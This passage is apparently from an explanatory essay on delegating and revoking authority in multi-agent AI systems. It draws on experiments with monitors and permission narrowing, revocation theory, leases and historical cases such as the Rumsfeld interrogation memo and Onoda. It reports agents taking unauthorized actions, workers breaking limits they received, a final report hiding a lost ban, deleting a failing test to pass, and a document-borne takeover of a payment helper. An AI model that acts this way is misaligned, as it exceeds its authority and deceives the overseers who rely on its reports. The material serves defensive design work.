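Chain had fewer unauthorized actions than Source. But the experiment had no live user, and the software automatically approved every request from the monitor. This automatic approval let through most of the unauthorized actions under Source. When Xu and colleagues rescored the same runs as if the user had refused every request, unauthorized actions under Source fell to 0.1% of tasks or less. Completion under Source fell by 5.8 points for Sol and by at most 1.1 for the other teams, and was still higher than under Chain for every team. The rescoring doesn't account for what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

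A real user would fall between these extremes. The monitor sent 1% to 3% of calls to the user, an average of less than one request per task, so a manager could plausibly read them all.

The check may not be the only cause of Source's results. Xu and colleagues also added text about the policy to the agents' prompts in the defended runs. In teams led by Sol, the share of runs with a lost limit then fell from about 45% to 1%. A monitor that only blocks calls could not have changed what agents wrote to each other, so the added text probably caused part of the drop.

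### Why Chain blocked so much of the work

The model that narrows the policy in Chain receives the inherited policy, the subtask, and the next agent's role and tools, but not the user's request. It has to predict what agents further down will need, and if it removes a permission that one of them needs, no agent below can restore it. Under Chain, the monitor refused 55% of the calls that Qwen's teams made.

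The errors also add up across handoffs. Suppose each handoff has a 5% chance of wrongly removing each needed permission, independently of the others. A task that needs four permissions would then have about a 54% chance of keeping all of them through three handoffs. Caution compounded in the same way when American units in Afghanistan tightened General McChrystal's directive, though soldiers, unlike agents, could complain to a reporter or a senator.

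This does not count against macaroons and other credentials that holders can narrow but not widen. They guarantee that $P_k \sqsubseteq P_0$, and that guarantee held in Chain because code enforced it. The trouble came from the language model's guesses about what to remove. If no agent had narrowed anything, every $P_i$ would have equaled $P_0$, and the monitor would have given the same verdicts under Chain as under Source.

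*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a version of the guarantee, assuming that the credential states the actual permissions and that the checkpoint verifying the credential can evaluate them. Like the subset rule, the proof sets an upper limit on a delegate's authority but no minimum.

MasDrift also doesn't test agents under attack, which is when narrowing is most useful. Under Source, every agent works under the user's full policy. If an attacker used a document to take over a helper that only needed to read invoices, the helper could still use every tool the policy allows, including the one that drafts payment batches. A narrower policy would prevent that. The results for Chain therefore include all the drawbacks of narrowing but not this benefit.

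The two defenses can be combined. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing permissions at each handoff and checking every privileged action against the principal's current authority. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a delegated goal must be narrower than its parent, but the source of authority stays the same and nothing a worker writes can add to it. If a plan fails, the agent can propose a different method that fits within what remains of the parent's goal. This would help a worker that started with a poor plan, but it would not restore a permission that the parent had lost.

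Better guesses about what access a subtask needs would also help. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a way of training agents to give a sub-agent exactly the access its subtask requires. The training tasks come with step-by-step procedures that show which resources each step uses, but the agent has to work out the permissions from the task and its surroundings without seeing the procedure. Chain could use a model trained this way for its narrowing step, but nobody appears to have tried it on MasDrift.

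### Constraint drift

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, had already given the wider problem a name, *constraint drift*. They say that a limit has force only if it is available when an agent acts, attached to the authority the agent is using, checkable against the effect of the action, and possible to reconstruct afterward. Drift happens when one of these weakens. They describe five forms:

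- memory drift, when a summary or stored note loses the limit;
- authority drift, when permission widens during delegation;
- information-flow drift, when private material leaks through messages or tool calls;
- accountability drift, when the records cannot show why an action was allowed;
- utility-induced drift, when an agent gets better results by weakening a limit, for example by deleting a failing test.

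By Yue's own account, her agent had the first of these problems. The immunization record involved at least two, because the ban was lost as the task passed down the chain and the final report then hid what had happened. Gemini's workers fit less well, since they seem to have received the limit and broken it. Li and colleagues might call that utility-induced, but the label would not explain why the same model took no reserved actions when working alone.

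Like Source, their remedy keeps limits outside the conversation. Each rule becomes a signed record with a version number, a scope and an expiry date, and software checks critical actions against the current set. Delegates also have narrower permissions, so the design includes part of Chain. Li and colleagues concede that many human wishes, such as "be careful with this data", cannot become such rules, and would leave those to written policy or a person.

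They tested only part of the design, by replaying 4,979 recorded runs in which agents handled private data. Filtering the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but agents still leaked data to each other in 68.8% of runs. Also checking each message and memory entry reduced those internal leaks to 4.6%. This supports checking at every step, but the replay did not include delegated permissions, so it provides no evidence about them. MasDrift provides some, and nobody seems to have repeated or challenged its experiments yet.

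Its tasks are synthetic, in English and confined to office work, so the results may not carry over to coding agents such as Codex, even though Xu and colleagues cite the July deletions as their motivation. They ran each combination of task, team and defense only once, and the users in their tasks never change their minds. Source writes its policy once, at the start, so if the finance manager lowered the ceiling to $30,000 halfway through the payment run, the monitor would keep enforcing $50,000 until someone replaced the policy.

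## Withdrawing authority that has been passed on

Replacing a policy affects only the software that reads it. If delegates have already copied the old policy or granted authority to others based on it, the principal must also withdraw those copies and grants. The US Department of Defense had this problem in 2003, after Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld withdrew his approval of harsh interrogation techniques for the prison at Guantanamo Bay.

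### Interrogation techniques that outlasted their approval

The techniques Rumsfeld approved on 2 December 2002 included stress positions, hooding, removing prisoners' clothes, 20-hour interrogations and frightening prisoners with dogs. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) traces several of them to a course that teaches American troops to withstand interrogation by enemies who ignore the Geneva Conventions. Lawyers for the armed services had objected before the approval. Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, objected afterwards, and on 15 January 2003 he told the Pentagon's general counsel that he would sign a memo setting out his concerns unless use of the techniques was about to stop. Rumsfeld rescinded the approval that day.

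Rumsfeld's *Counter-Resistance Techniques* (2003) is a one-page memo addressed only to the head of Southern Command, which was responsible for Guantanamo. It cancels the December approval for interrogations "at Guantanamo" and lets the commander request particular techniques case by case. It doesn't mention other commands or copies of the approval, which had already reached Afghanistan.

| Date | Event |
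|---|---|
| 2 December 2002 | Rumsfeld approves the techniques for Guantanamo |
| 10 January 2003 | A special operations task force in Afghanistan adopts written procedures that include stress positions and isolation |
| 15 January | Rumsfeld withdraws his approval |
| 24 January | A military lawyer for the conventional forces in Afghanistan lists the techniques they use and recommends more, including dogs and removal of clothing |
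| February | A task force preparing for Iraq copies the Afghan task force's procedures, by now including dogs, and changes the letterhead |
| July and August | Interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison propose a policy based on that task force's rules |
| 14 September | The American commander in Iraq issues a policy that allows stress positions and dogs |
| 12 October | After military lawyers object, the commander issues a narrower policy that leaves the use of dogs unclear |

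Captain Carolyn Wood, who ran the intelligence section at the Bagram detention site in Afghanistan, had asked Guantanamo what its interrogators were allowed to do. An officer at Guantanamo told the committee that a colleague had replied by faxing Rumsfeld's December memo. The officer did not know whether anyone had also sent the rescission. Wood moved to Abu Ghraib in August 2003. She and her staff took the task force's policy, "cleaned up some of the grammar", changed the heading and signature block, and submitted it to their superiors as their own proposal.

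The lawyer who wrote the 24 January memo knew about the rescission and mentioned it, so a missing fax cannot explain everything. A later Pentagon review by Vice Admiral Albert Church found that the command in Afghanistan still treated the techniques as available because no higher headquarters had told it otherwise. Central Command, which was responsible for Afghanistan and Iraq, was still asking for approval to use them in April.

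Rumsfeld had never approved the techniques for Afghanistan. On 11 January the task force's lawyer there called his approval for Guantanamo "the most persuasive argument" for using similar methods, and suggested asking Central Command whether the approval applied in Afghanistan. It served as a precedent, so when Rumsfeld withdrew it four days later, he weakened the argument but did not formally cancel anything there. Rumsfeld had approved the techniques for prisoners to whom President Bush had denied the protection of the Geneva Conventions, but they then reached Iraq, where the Conventions applied.

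The documents clearly show this route, but they don't show how much of the interrogators' conduct depended on Rumsfeld's approval. A team from the Afghan task force visited Guantanamo in October 2002, before he gave his approval, and the task force was discussing similar methods later that month. Interrogators at Bagram were already using stress positions and sleep deprivation before the task force wrote its procedures. The interrogator who drafted those procedures told investigators that the Guantanamo techniques had not influenced the choice of methods, but the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that Rumsfeld's memo had influenced it.

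Officials also disagreed about whether the approved techniques led to abuse. The Senate Armed Services Committee concluded that Rumsfeld's approval was a direct cause of abuse at Guantanamo and contributed to abusive techniques in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Department of Defense's *Church Report Positive Points* (2005), a digest of Church's findings, states that the abuses in Iraq "appear unrelated to any approved interrogation policies". The American Civil Liberties Union disputes this in *Pentagon Releases Whitewash Report on Detainee Abuse*, which points out that Church also called the spread of techniques to Iraq "neither accidental nor uncontrolled".

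Politics added to the disagreement. National Review (2008) published a statement by six Republican members of the committee and presented it as a rebuttal of the impression that the chairman, Carl Levin, had created. Levin (2009), in *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody*, called the report a condemnation of officials who had tried to blame low-ranking soldiers.

Church's two findings are compatible, since commanders may have spread the techniques deliberately while the worst abuse broke even the permissive rules. But if the spread was deliberate, better delivery of the rescission would have solved only part of the problem. Another digest, the Department of Defense's *Church Report* (2005), infers that a single policy for every theater would solve the rest. The headquarters that wrote the policy would decide where each technique applied, so units in Afghanistan would have had no precedent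 to interpret.

### Recursive withdrawal in databases

Database designers faced a simpler form of the problem in the 1970s. It was simpler because their software recorded every grant. In *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (1976), Patricia Griffiths and Bradford Wade described the rules for System R, an experimental IBM database. A user who created a table could let others read or change it, and could also let them pass that permission on. If the creator later withdrew a grant, the system needed a rule for handling the grants that depended on it.

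Griffiths and Wade's answer was that the permissions should end up as if nobody had ever made the withdrawn grant. Write $G_1, \dots, G_n$ for the grants in order, and $R_i$ for the withdrawal of the $i$-th. Then

$$G_1, \dots, G_n, R_i \;\equiv\; G_1, \dots, G_{i-1}, G_{i+1}, \dots, G_n .$$

This makes withdrawal *recursive*. If a user loses a permission, the system also cancels the grants the user could not have made without it, then the grants that depended on those, and so on.

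Suppose the agents in the payment run pass on permission to read the invoices, each time with the right to pass it on again.

| Time | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Manager | Lead agent |
| 20 | Lead agent | Ledger agent |
| 30 | Manager | Checking agent |
| 40 | Checking agent | Lead agent |

At time 50 the manager withdraws the grant made at time 10. The lead agent can still read the invoices, because the checking agent gave it the same permission at time 40. But the ledger agent loses access, because the lead agent gave it permission at time 20 and, without the withdrawn grant, had none to pass on until time 40. System R found such cases by comparing timestamps, keeping a grant only if its issuer still held an older one.

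The timestamps also stop two delegates from preserving each other's authority after a withdrawal. Suppose the lead agent had received its second grant from the ledger agent instead of the checking agent. After the withdrawal, the lead and ledger agents would each still have a grant from the other, though neither could trace its permission back to the manager. The system cancels both grants because the timestamps show that the lead agent passed on its permission at time 20, before it received its only remaining grant.

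Ronald Fagin showed in *On an Authorization Mechanism* (1978) that System R could withdraw authority that should have remained. It stored at most one grant of each kind between the same two users. Suppose the lead agent had repeated its grant to the ledger agent at time 45. If the system kept only the record from time 20, the manager's withdrawal would leave the ledger agent with no authority, even though the lead agent was entitled to make the later grant. Fagin corrected this by storing both grants, and he proved that the corrected system gives the result the rule requires.

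The rule fits a grant that should never have existed, such as one made by mistake or to an impostor. It fits less well when an employee with valid authority changes jobs, because everyone that employee had legitimately authorized would lose access at the same time. The rule also covers only permissions, so cancelling the ledger agent's right to read an invoice in a database doesn't undo a payment the agent made after reading it.

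Recursive withdrawal of Rumsfeld's approval would have cancelled only the authority that somebody had recorded as depending on it, and nobody had recorded that the Afghan procedures did. When an agent copies a restriction or permission into its own instructions, that doesn't create such a record either. A company that wants recursive withdrawal therefore has to make agents issue grants through a system that tracks them.

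### Three choices in a withdrawal

*Revocations: A Classification* (2001), by Åsa Hagström, Sushil Jajodia and colleagues, describes eight kinds of withdrawal, which result from three choices with two options each.

*Propagation* is whether a withdrawal reaches delegates further down the chain. A local withdrawal affects only the delegate itself, while a global one also removes the authority that the delegate passed on, as in System R. If a company replaces its lead agent with a newer model, it may want a local withdrawal so that the ledger agent keeps working. The manager then takes over as the issuer of the grants the old agent made. If someone has stolen the lead agent's credentials, a global withdrawal is safer.

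*Dominance* determines whether a withdrawal also removes other grants to the same delegate. Suppose the ledger agent has permission to read invoices from both the manager and the checking agent, which got its own permission from the manager. A weak withdrawal by the manager removes only the manager's grant, so the ledger agent can still read invoices. A strong withdrawal also removes the grant made by the checking agent, because the checking agent's authority depends on the manager. It would not remove a grant made by the head of purchasing, whose authority does not come from the manager.

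*Resilience* means that a withdrawal still holds if someone later grants the same permission. If a withdrawal only deletes a grant, another authorized person can issue the permission again. A resilient withdrawal adds a prohibition that overrides permissions, including later ones. Congress did something similar with the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which barred subjecting prisoners in the Defense Department's custody to any technique not listed in the Army's interrogation manual. After that, a commander could not bring back stress positions by signing a new policy.

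Rumsfeld's rescission was close to the weakest of the eight kinds. It deleted one grant to one command, left other commands' rules alone and described how to ask for the techniques again. He may have intended this. Three months later he approved a new list of 24 techniques for Guantanamo, which omitted many of the earlier ones. But a principal who wants a practice to stop everywhere has to say so, because the word "rescinded" doesn't specify any of the three choices.

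### Same permissions, different futures

A recursive withdrawal depends on knowing where each permission came from. In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) work out how much of that history a system has to keep. They start with an organization that has authorized one agent, which in turn has authorized a second agent to export data. In one case, that is the second agent's only source of authority, and in the other, the organization has also authorized it directly.

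Both agents are allowed to export data in either version, so a list of current permissions would be the same in both. If the organization then withdraws its grant to the first agent, the second must stop exporting in one version and may continue in the other, so no one can tell from the list alone whether the second agent must stop.

To make this precise, let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $z$ a possible future sequence of grants, withdrawals and uses. The *residual authorization state* is the set of futures in which every step would be allowed:

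$$\rho(h) = \{\, z : hz \text{ is valid} \,\}.$$

A system that must always answer correctly may treat two histories as the same only if $\rho(h) = \rho(h')$. Choi and colleagues prove that for $N \ge 2$ delegates, at least

$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

different residual states can agree completely on who can reach whom through chains of grants.

With the three delegates in the payment run, the formula gives $2^3 = 8$. The proof starts from a chain of grants from the manager to the lead agent, then to the checking agent, then to the ledger agent, which already gives all three agents the permission. Adding any of the three possible shortcuts to this chain changes nobody's current access. For each shortcut, a suitable withdrawal reveals whether it exists.

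| Possible shortcut | Direct grants to withdraw | Who then tries to act |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to checking agent | Lead agent's to checking agent | Checking agent |
| Manager to ledger agent | Lead agent's and checking agent's to ledger agent | Ledger agent |
| Lead agent to ledger agent | Manager's and checking agent's to ledger agent | Ledger agent |

In each row, the attempt succeeds only if the shortcut exists. Each of the three shortcuts may or may not exist, so there are eight possible histories. A system that treats any two of them as the same will fail at least one of these tests.

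Under Choi and colleagues' cascading rule, a grant remains valid as long as its issuer still has a path to the original source, regardless of timestamps. In the earlier example with grants at times 10 to 40, the ledger agent would keep its access because the lead agent still has a path to the manager through the checking agent. Under Griffiths and Wade's rule, the ledger agent would lose its access. Two correct systems can therefore produce different results if nobody has specified which kind of withdrawal the principal wants.

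If nobody could withdraw a grant, a system could record who has each permission with one bit per delegate. With withdrawal, the number of bits grows with the square of the number of delegates, because any direct grant might affect who still has the permission later. Three delegates need 9 bits instead of 3, and a hundred need about 10,000 instead of 100. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since 10,000 bits is little more than a kilobyte. But summarizing the record is risky, because the summary may omit a grant that is needed later.

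Limiting each delegate to one grantor per permission reduces the memory required, which then grows roughly as $N \log N$. But a delegate can no longer keep a grant from a second legitimate grantor as a backup.

A system that tolerates some errors can also store less information, but only up to a point. Suppose the shortcuts in the proof are present or absent at random, and a system keeps only half of the information about them. Choi and colleagues' bound implies that it will be wrong about a randomly chosen shortcut at least 11% of the time. No amount of computation can bring the error rate below that unless the system can go back to the original records.

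### What summaries leave out

Choi and colleagues also gave language models pairs of histories like these. The two histories in each pair had the same current permissions, later withdrawal and final question, but opposite correct answers. A model scored only if it got both right.

Given only a short summary of events, three of four open models (Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4) got none of the 16 pairs right, and the fourth got two. When the test also supplied a decision from a trusted record of the grants, three models got all 16 right and the other got 15. With a placebo in the same format but no information from the record, no model got any pair right.

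The high scores show that the models used a correct answer when they received one, which is the minimum a company would need. The low scores are not good evidence of how well the models reason. A program produced the summaries by extracting up to 256 tokens of events under a fixed rule. In a related test with GPT-5.6, both summaries in every pair were identical, so no reader could have got both answers right. GPT-5.6 answered none of the 32 pairs correctly from these summaries and 30 from the full histories.

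Another test is closer to the compaction that caused Summer Yue to lose her emails. Qwen and Gemma had to keep their own notes, updating them eight times as new events arrived, before seeing the final question. The table shows how many of 96 pairs each model then got right.

| Information available for the final answer | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record of the grants | 94 | 88 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
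| The model's own notes | 57 | 61 |

The exact record would have fitted within the size limit every time, so lack of space does not explain the drop. In all 32 pairs that involved a cascading withdrawal, Gemma's notes were inconsistent as records. For example, they could keep a grant without the one it depended on. When Choi and colleagues discarded the inconsistent entries, the remaining ones yielded the right answers to a fixed set of test questions in 31 of the 32 pairs. Where grants had expired, Gemma's notes passed the same kind of check in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma still answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

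These tests are small and artificial and use few models, and their simple withdrawals may be easier or harder to handle than those in a real company. But the theorem does not depend on the models. An agent that carries the summary "I may read the invoices" can act correctly for weeks and then be unable to tell whether a particular withdrawal affects that permission. A better summary would name every source of each permission. Keeping the grants in a ledger outside the agents and checking it before each action would be safer still.

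Software can also block an unauthorized action regardless of the agent's judgment. Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two sets of 128 runs. In one set, the system only advised the model, and all eight actions took effect. In the other, a gate checked each action against the ledger, and none did. The gate did not improve the model's judgment, and it would not help if the ledger did not include the withdrawal.

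### The printing firm

When the finance manager removes the printing firm from the vendor list, the lead agent's summary might read "printing firm: approved vendor". The firm may be approved only because the manager listed it at the start of the month, or the head of purchasing may also have approved it under an annual contract. The summary is the same in both cases. If the software deletes the manager's approval, payments to the firm will stop in the first case but may continue in the second.

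The manager wants them to stop in both cases because the invoices are in dispute. This calls for what Hagström and colleagues term a resilient withdrawal, such as "No one may pay the printing firm until I lift this ban." If the manager's authority covers purchasing's contracts, the ban overrides both approvals, and an agent does not need to know where either came from. The agent still has to know about the ban, but the software that enforces the payment ceiling can take care of that.

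Lifting the ban when the dispute ends would restore the purchasing department's approval if it is still valid, but not the manager's if the manager has deleted it. A company therefore has to keep its records of these approvals during the ban, even though nobody needs them until the ban is lifted.

The manager also has to decide how far the withdrawal should reach. The checking agent should stop marking the firm's invoices as ready to pay, and any payment permission derived from the firm's place on the list should end. But the checking agent may still need to read the invoices to resolve the dispute, so a recursive withdrawal that removed every permission connected with the firm would be another case of over-narrowing. How to handle a batch the ledger agent has already begun is a separate question that depends on timing as well as authority.

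### Hiroo Onoda and proof of withdrawal

A delegate who is told that their authority has been withdrawn also has to decide whether the message is real. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, took almost thirty years to accept such a message. The army sent him to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 to help disrupt an American landing. His superiors forbade him to surrender or kill himself, and promised to come back for him however long it took.

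Japan surrendered in August 1945. Onoda, hiding in the hills with three other soldiers, saw a leaflet that autumn announcing the end of the war. The men thought it was a trick, partly because someone had shot at them days before. Aircraft later dropped a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines. They studied it and decided it was a forgery. Over the years they also dismissed letters and photographs from their families, and Onoda thought his brother, calling through a loudspeaker, was an impostor.

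One of the four left the group in 1949 and surrendered the next year. Two others died in gunfights, the second in 1972, leaving only Onoda. By most accounts the group killed about 30 islanders. In February 1974 a young Japanese traveler, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda, who said he would stop only if his commander ordered him to. The Japanese government located Yoshimi Taniguchi, a former major who had given Onoda orders in 1944 and now sold books. On 9 March Taniguchi met him on Lubang and read out an order ending his duties, and Onoda laid down his arms.

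Onoda's suspicion was reasonable at first, because an enemy who wanted to capture him would have dropped the same kind of leaflets. But he applied the same standard after years of evidence, and took each new sign that the war was over as further proof of how elaborate the deception was. His orders had no end date and no agreed way for anyone to cancel them, other than the promise that someone would come back.

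Onoda rejected the leaflet withdrawing his orders in Yamashita's name because he could not verify it, even though Yamashita had held authority over every Japanese soldier on the islands. The withdrawal he finally accepted came from Taniguchi, whom he could recognize but who had no military authority left, because the army they had both served no longer existed.

Software can more easily link a withdrawal to the original grant. The finance manager could sign both with the same cryptographic key, and the ledger agent's payment service could check the signatures. But the manager might lose the key or leave the company, as Onoda's commander left the army. The grant should therefore name someone else who may withdraw it, and the service should be able to verify that person's signature too.

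The proof required should also depend on what the message asks for. A forged order to stop paying the printing firm would delay a payment, while a forged order to resume could send money that the company never gets back. It makes sense for an agent to pause on an unverified order to stop, check with the manager, and resume only on a verified order to do so. An attacker could abuse this to hold up payments, so the company would have to notice repeated false alarms. Similarly, Onoda could have stopped raiding the islanders in 1945 while he looked for better proof, even if he did not believe the leaflets enough to surrender.

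## Keeping every agent on the current version of its authority

A ledger agent that would obey a withdrawal immediately may not have received it yet, because the manager's change has to pass through the lead agent and the checking agent first. This differs from the case of Hiroo Onoda, who heard early that his war was over and refused to believe it.

### How long an old grant can last

Suppose $k$ agents form a chain. Each keeps a copy of the manager's grant and replaces it every $L$ seconds with whatever the agent above it holds. In the worst case, the manager changes the grant just after the lead agent has fetched its copy, so the lead agent works from the old one for almost $L$ seconds. If the checking agent fetches just before the lead agent gets the new version, it stays out of date for almost another $L$ seconds, and so on down the chain. Ignoring the time messages take to travel, the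 last agent's delay can approach

$$D_{\max} = kL .$$

If the agents refresh at unrelated moments, each step adds $L/2$ on average, so the typical delay is about half the maximum.

An agent that makes $r$ payments per second can make up to about $rkL$ payments on stale authority. Say the manager has approved a long list of small invoices, the ledger agent pays two a minute, and all three agents refresh every ten minutes. If the manager then withdraws the approval, the ledger agent can make up to 60 more payments, with an average of 30.

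An expiry time lowers the maximum if every copy inherits it. If the manager's grant lasts ten minutes and each copy keeps the original expiry time, all the copies expire together, regardless of the number of handoffs. The ledger agent then makes at most 20 payments after a withdrawal. But if each agent restarts the ten minutes when it makes a copy, the maximum goes back to $kL$, because an agent can pass on a grant in its last second. The subset rule for credentials forbids restarting the ten minutes by requiring $t_{i+1} \le t_i$.

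The drawback of the lower maximum is that renewed grants must reach the ledger agent before the old ones expire. If every agent fetches a new copy every $p$ seconds, the ledger agent's copy can be $kp$ seconds old by the time it fetches the next. The grant must last at least that long, or the agent will sometimes stop unnecessarily. With three agents and a ten-minute expiry, each agent has to fetch at least every 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If every fetch worked, agents that fetched this often would never be more than ten minutes behind, even without an expiry time. The expiry time maintains that limit even if a message gets lost or the lead agent crashes.

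### Leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes how to use expiring rights for copies of files. A *lease* gives its holder specified rights for a limited time. In the paper's example, a workstation without a disk fetches a program from a server with a ten-second lease. If the user runs the program again five seconds later, the workstation can use its copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server. When someone installs a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If it cannot reach one, it waits until that lease expires.

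Here the change takes effect only after the old copies have been given up or have expired, whereas in the payment run the manager's change took effect first and the copies were updated later. Waiting doesn't help when the manager wants to stop payments, since the ledger agent can keep paying in the meantime, but it is useful when authority moves from one agent to another. If a company replaces its ledger agent, the new one should get permission to pay only after the old one has given up its lease or the lease has expired. Otherwise both might pay the same invoice.

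Leases also depend on clocks. If the server grants a term $t_s$, the holder should treat the lease as lasting only

$$t_c = \max(0,\; t_s - d - \varepsilon),$$

where $d$ is the time the lease takes to arrive and $\varepsilon$ allows for clocks that disagree. A server that crashes must still honor the leases it granted beforehand. The easiest way is to remember the longest term it has granted and, after restarting, delay all changes for that long. It must also stop granting new leases on a file while a change is waiting, or the change might never happen.

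A short lease limits the delay but needs more renewals. If a holder uses its right $R$ times per second, each renewal covers about $1 + Rt_c$ uses. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements of file access, a ten-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies current to a tenth of what checking on every access would require. The server's total traffic was 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired.

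A payment agent works much more slowly. At two payments a minute, a ten-second lease covers an average of 1.33 payments and saves only a quarter of the checks. A ten-minute lease saves 95% of them but allows up to 20 payments on stale authority. Checking before every payment would take only two checks a minute, so a lease is hardly worth using.

### Version numbers

An expiry time does not stop a command that is already on its way. The ledger agent might check its grant at 10:00 and send a payment order that the network delivers at 10:05, after the manager has changed the rules. To block such orders, the company can number each version of the grant and require every command to carry its version number. The payment service stores the lowest number it still accepts. When the manager issues version 8, the service raises its minimum from 7 to 8 and rejects any order marked 7, no matter when the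 agent sent it. The number has to be part of a signed credential so that an agent can't write 8 on an old order.

The serial numbers on rules-of-engagement messages let an officer notice that one is missing. With version numbers, the payment service does the checking, so the ledger agent doesn't have to notice a missed update. The service could also be out of date, but a company usually has far fewer payment services than agents, and it can notify them directly instead of through the chain.

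### Approving what no version allowed

The checks on a single payment may happen at different times, and the rules may change between them. Suppose version 7 lets the agents pay the printing firm but caps each payment at $10,000. At 10:20 the manager issues version 8, which removes the firm and raises the cap to $30,000 because a large equipment bill is due. An $18,000 invoice from the printing firm is in the queue.

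| Check on the $18,000 invoice | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vendor on the list? | Yes | No |
| Is the amount within the cap? | No | Yes |

The checking agent looks up the vendor in version 7 at 10:10, and the vendor is allowed. The ledger agent checks the amount against version 8 at 10:30, and the amount is allowed. Both results were correct at the time, but together they let through a payment that both versions forbid.

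In *Safety and Consistency in Policy-Based Authorization Systems (Extended Version)*, Lee and Winslett (2006) studied systems that collect credentials from several parties over time before deciding on access. They showed that the most intuitive notion of consistency can be unsafe, and they proposed stricter levels and low-overhead ways to reach them. In their view, the level a system needs depends only on the security requirements of whoever evaluates the policy.

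Lee later worked with Iskander, Wilkinson and colleagues (2011), in *Enforcing Policy and Data Consistency of Cloud Transactions*, on levels defined by version numbers. Write $v_i$ for the version of the policy that server $i$ uses during a transaction, and $v^*$ for the latest version. Then

$$\text{view consistency: } v_i = v_j \text{ for all } i, j; \qquad \text{global consistency: } v_i = v^* \text{ for all } i .$$

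Either level would have stopped the $18,000 payment. They differ when every server is equally out of date. If both checks used version 7 at 10:30, an $8,000 payment to the printing firm would satisfy view consistency but not global consistency.

Iskander and colleagues also compared checking once, just before a transaction becomes final, with checking at every step and again at the end. The single check is usually faster, but the system may have to throw away finished work. In their model, a transaction that fails the final check can be undone, and users see none of its data before then. AI agents seldom work under such conditions. If an agent has read a confidential contract or emailed a vendor, a later check can't undo that. A final check is enough for a payment as long as the rules can't change between the check and the payment, but reading documents and sending emails need their own checks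 beforehand.

This is harder when chains cross company boundaries. *Lightweight Consistency Enforcement Schemes for Distributed Proofs with Hidden Subtrees* covers systems where probably no single party knows every step behind an authorization. A party asking about those steps then has trouble telling whether the answers all describe the same moment.

### How Zanzibar limits staleness

In *Zanzibar*, Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) described Google's system for deciding who may do what in services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. They reported that it stored more than two trillion permission lists, copied them to tens of data centers and handled millions of checks per second. Comparing every check with the newest data worldwide would have been too slow, so most checks used a nearby copy that might be slightly out of date.

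An outdated permission list can cause what the Zanzibar paper calls the "new enemy" problem. For example, Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add something to it. If Zanzibar uses a permission list from before the removal, Bob can read the new text, which Alice wanted to keep from him.

To prevent this, Zanzibar checks the latest permissions whenever someone changes a document. It then returns a token called a *zookie*, with a timestamp later than any permission change made before the edit. The service stores the zookie with the new text and includes it in later requests to read that text. Zanzibar may answer from any copy of the permissions at least as recent as the timestamp, which in this example means any copy it uses includes Bob's removal.

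The zookie uses the order of events, rather than a fixed number of seconds, to set how fresh a check must be. Bob might still open the old version of the document for a short time, but he could have read that version before Alice removed him. In the payment run, the manager's amendment could carry a similar token, which the agents would attach to any request based on the amendment. Paying an invoice is closer to changing a document than to reading one, so it should be checked against the latest rules.

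### What survives a cancelled task

The manager may cancel the whole payment run instead of changing its rules. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the run's authority may still be in use after it is cancelled. A task can queue or schedule jobs, reserve money or obtain further credentials, and any of these can continue after the task ends.

| What the manager learns | What could still happen |
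|---|---|
| The lead agent has acknowledged the cancellation | A sub-agent on another system keeps working |
| The ledger agent's program has stopped | A payment scheduled for Friday goes out |
| The company has revoked the agent's token | A second token, obtained with the first, still works |
| The payment service has nothing left in its queue | An order it has just sent is about to reach the bank |

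In both the Model Context Protocol and A2A (a protocol for communication between agents), cancellation is a request. The other system may try to stop, but its reply doesn't prove that it has stopped. Zhu and Wang do not treat this as a flaw, because a remote service may already have gone too far to stop. Work can also continue through automatic retries. Zhou and Zhang point out that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, such as a payment that the bank made but whose confirmation was lost.

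*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes that withdrawing authority should prevent new uses of it without erasing purchases or promises that another party has already accepted. If the bank has accepted a payment to the printing firm, the manager can ask for the money back, but that request is a new action and needs its own authority.

Stopping everything connected with the task would also be a mistake, because the purchasing department may be using the same ledger agent for its own work, under authority that didn't come from the manager.

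### Proving that withdrawn authority is finished

Zhu and Wang designed a protocol to show that withdrawn authority can no longer have any effect. They call this state *quiescence*. It applies to one source of authority, so agents can continue work that somebody else has authorized.

The protocol begins by ending the current *epoch*, which is a version number for the source of authority. If the manager withdraws the authority for the payment run at 10:20, the central record moves from epoch 7 to epoch 8 in a single step. After that, nobody can issue, pass on or enlarge authority under epoch 7. The same step fixes a list of the services and channels the old authority could reach and a list of the messages already sent under it. Agents that already hold authority from epoch 7 can still use it for now.

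Each service then writes a barrier entry in its own log and refuses any request under epoch 7 that comes after it. Actions the service accepted before the barrier remain valid, but those still open at 10:20 or accepted after that time need a signed receipt. If the payment service writes its barrier at 10:23, a payment it accepted at 10:22 counts as made and appears in the evidence. Each service compares requests only with its own barrier, so the services' clocks do not have to agree.

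Messages between services need separate accounting. The payment service might truthfully report that it has no work left just after sending an order to the bank, and the bank might truthfully report the same just before the order arrives. The protocol therefore gives each message a unique identifier. A message must end in exactly one of three ways: the recipient accepts it into work that it accounts for, a barrier rejects it, or it expires. Let $T$ be the list of messages fixed at 10:20, $S$ the messages that senders report and $E$ the messages with a recorded ending. The protocol requires

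$$S = T = E .$$

Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

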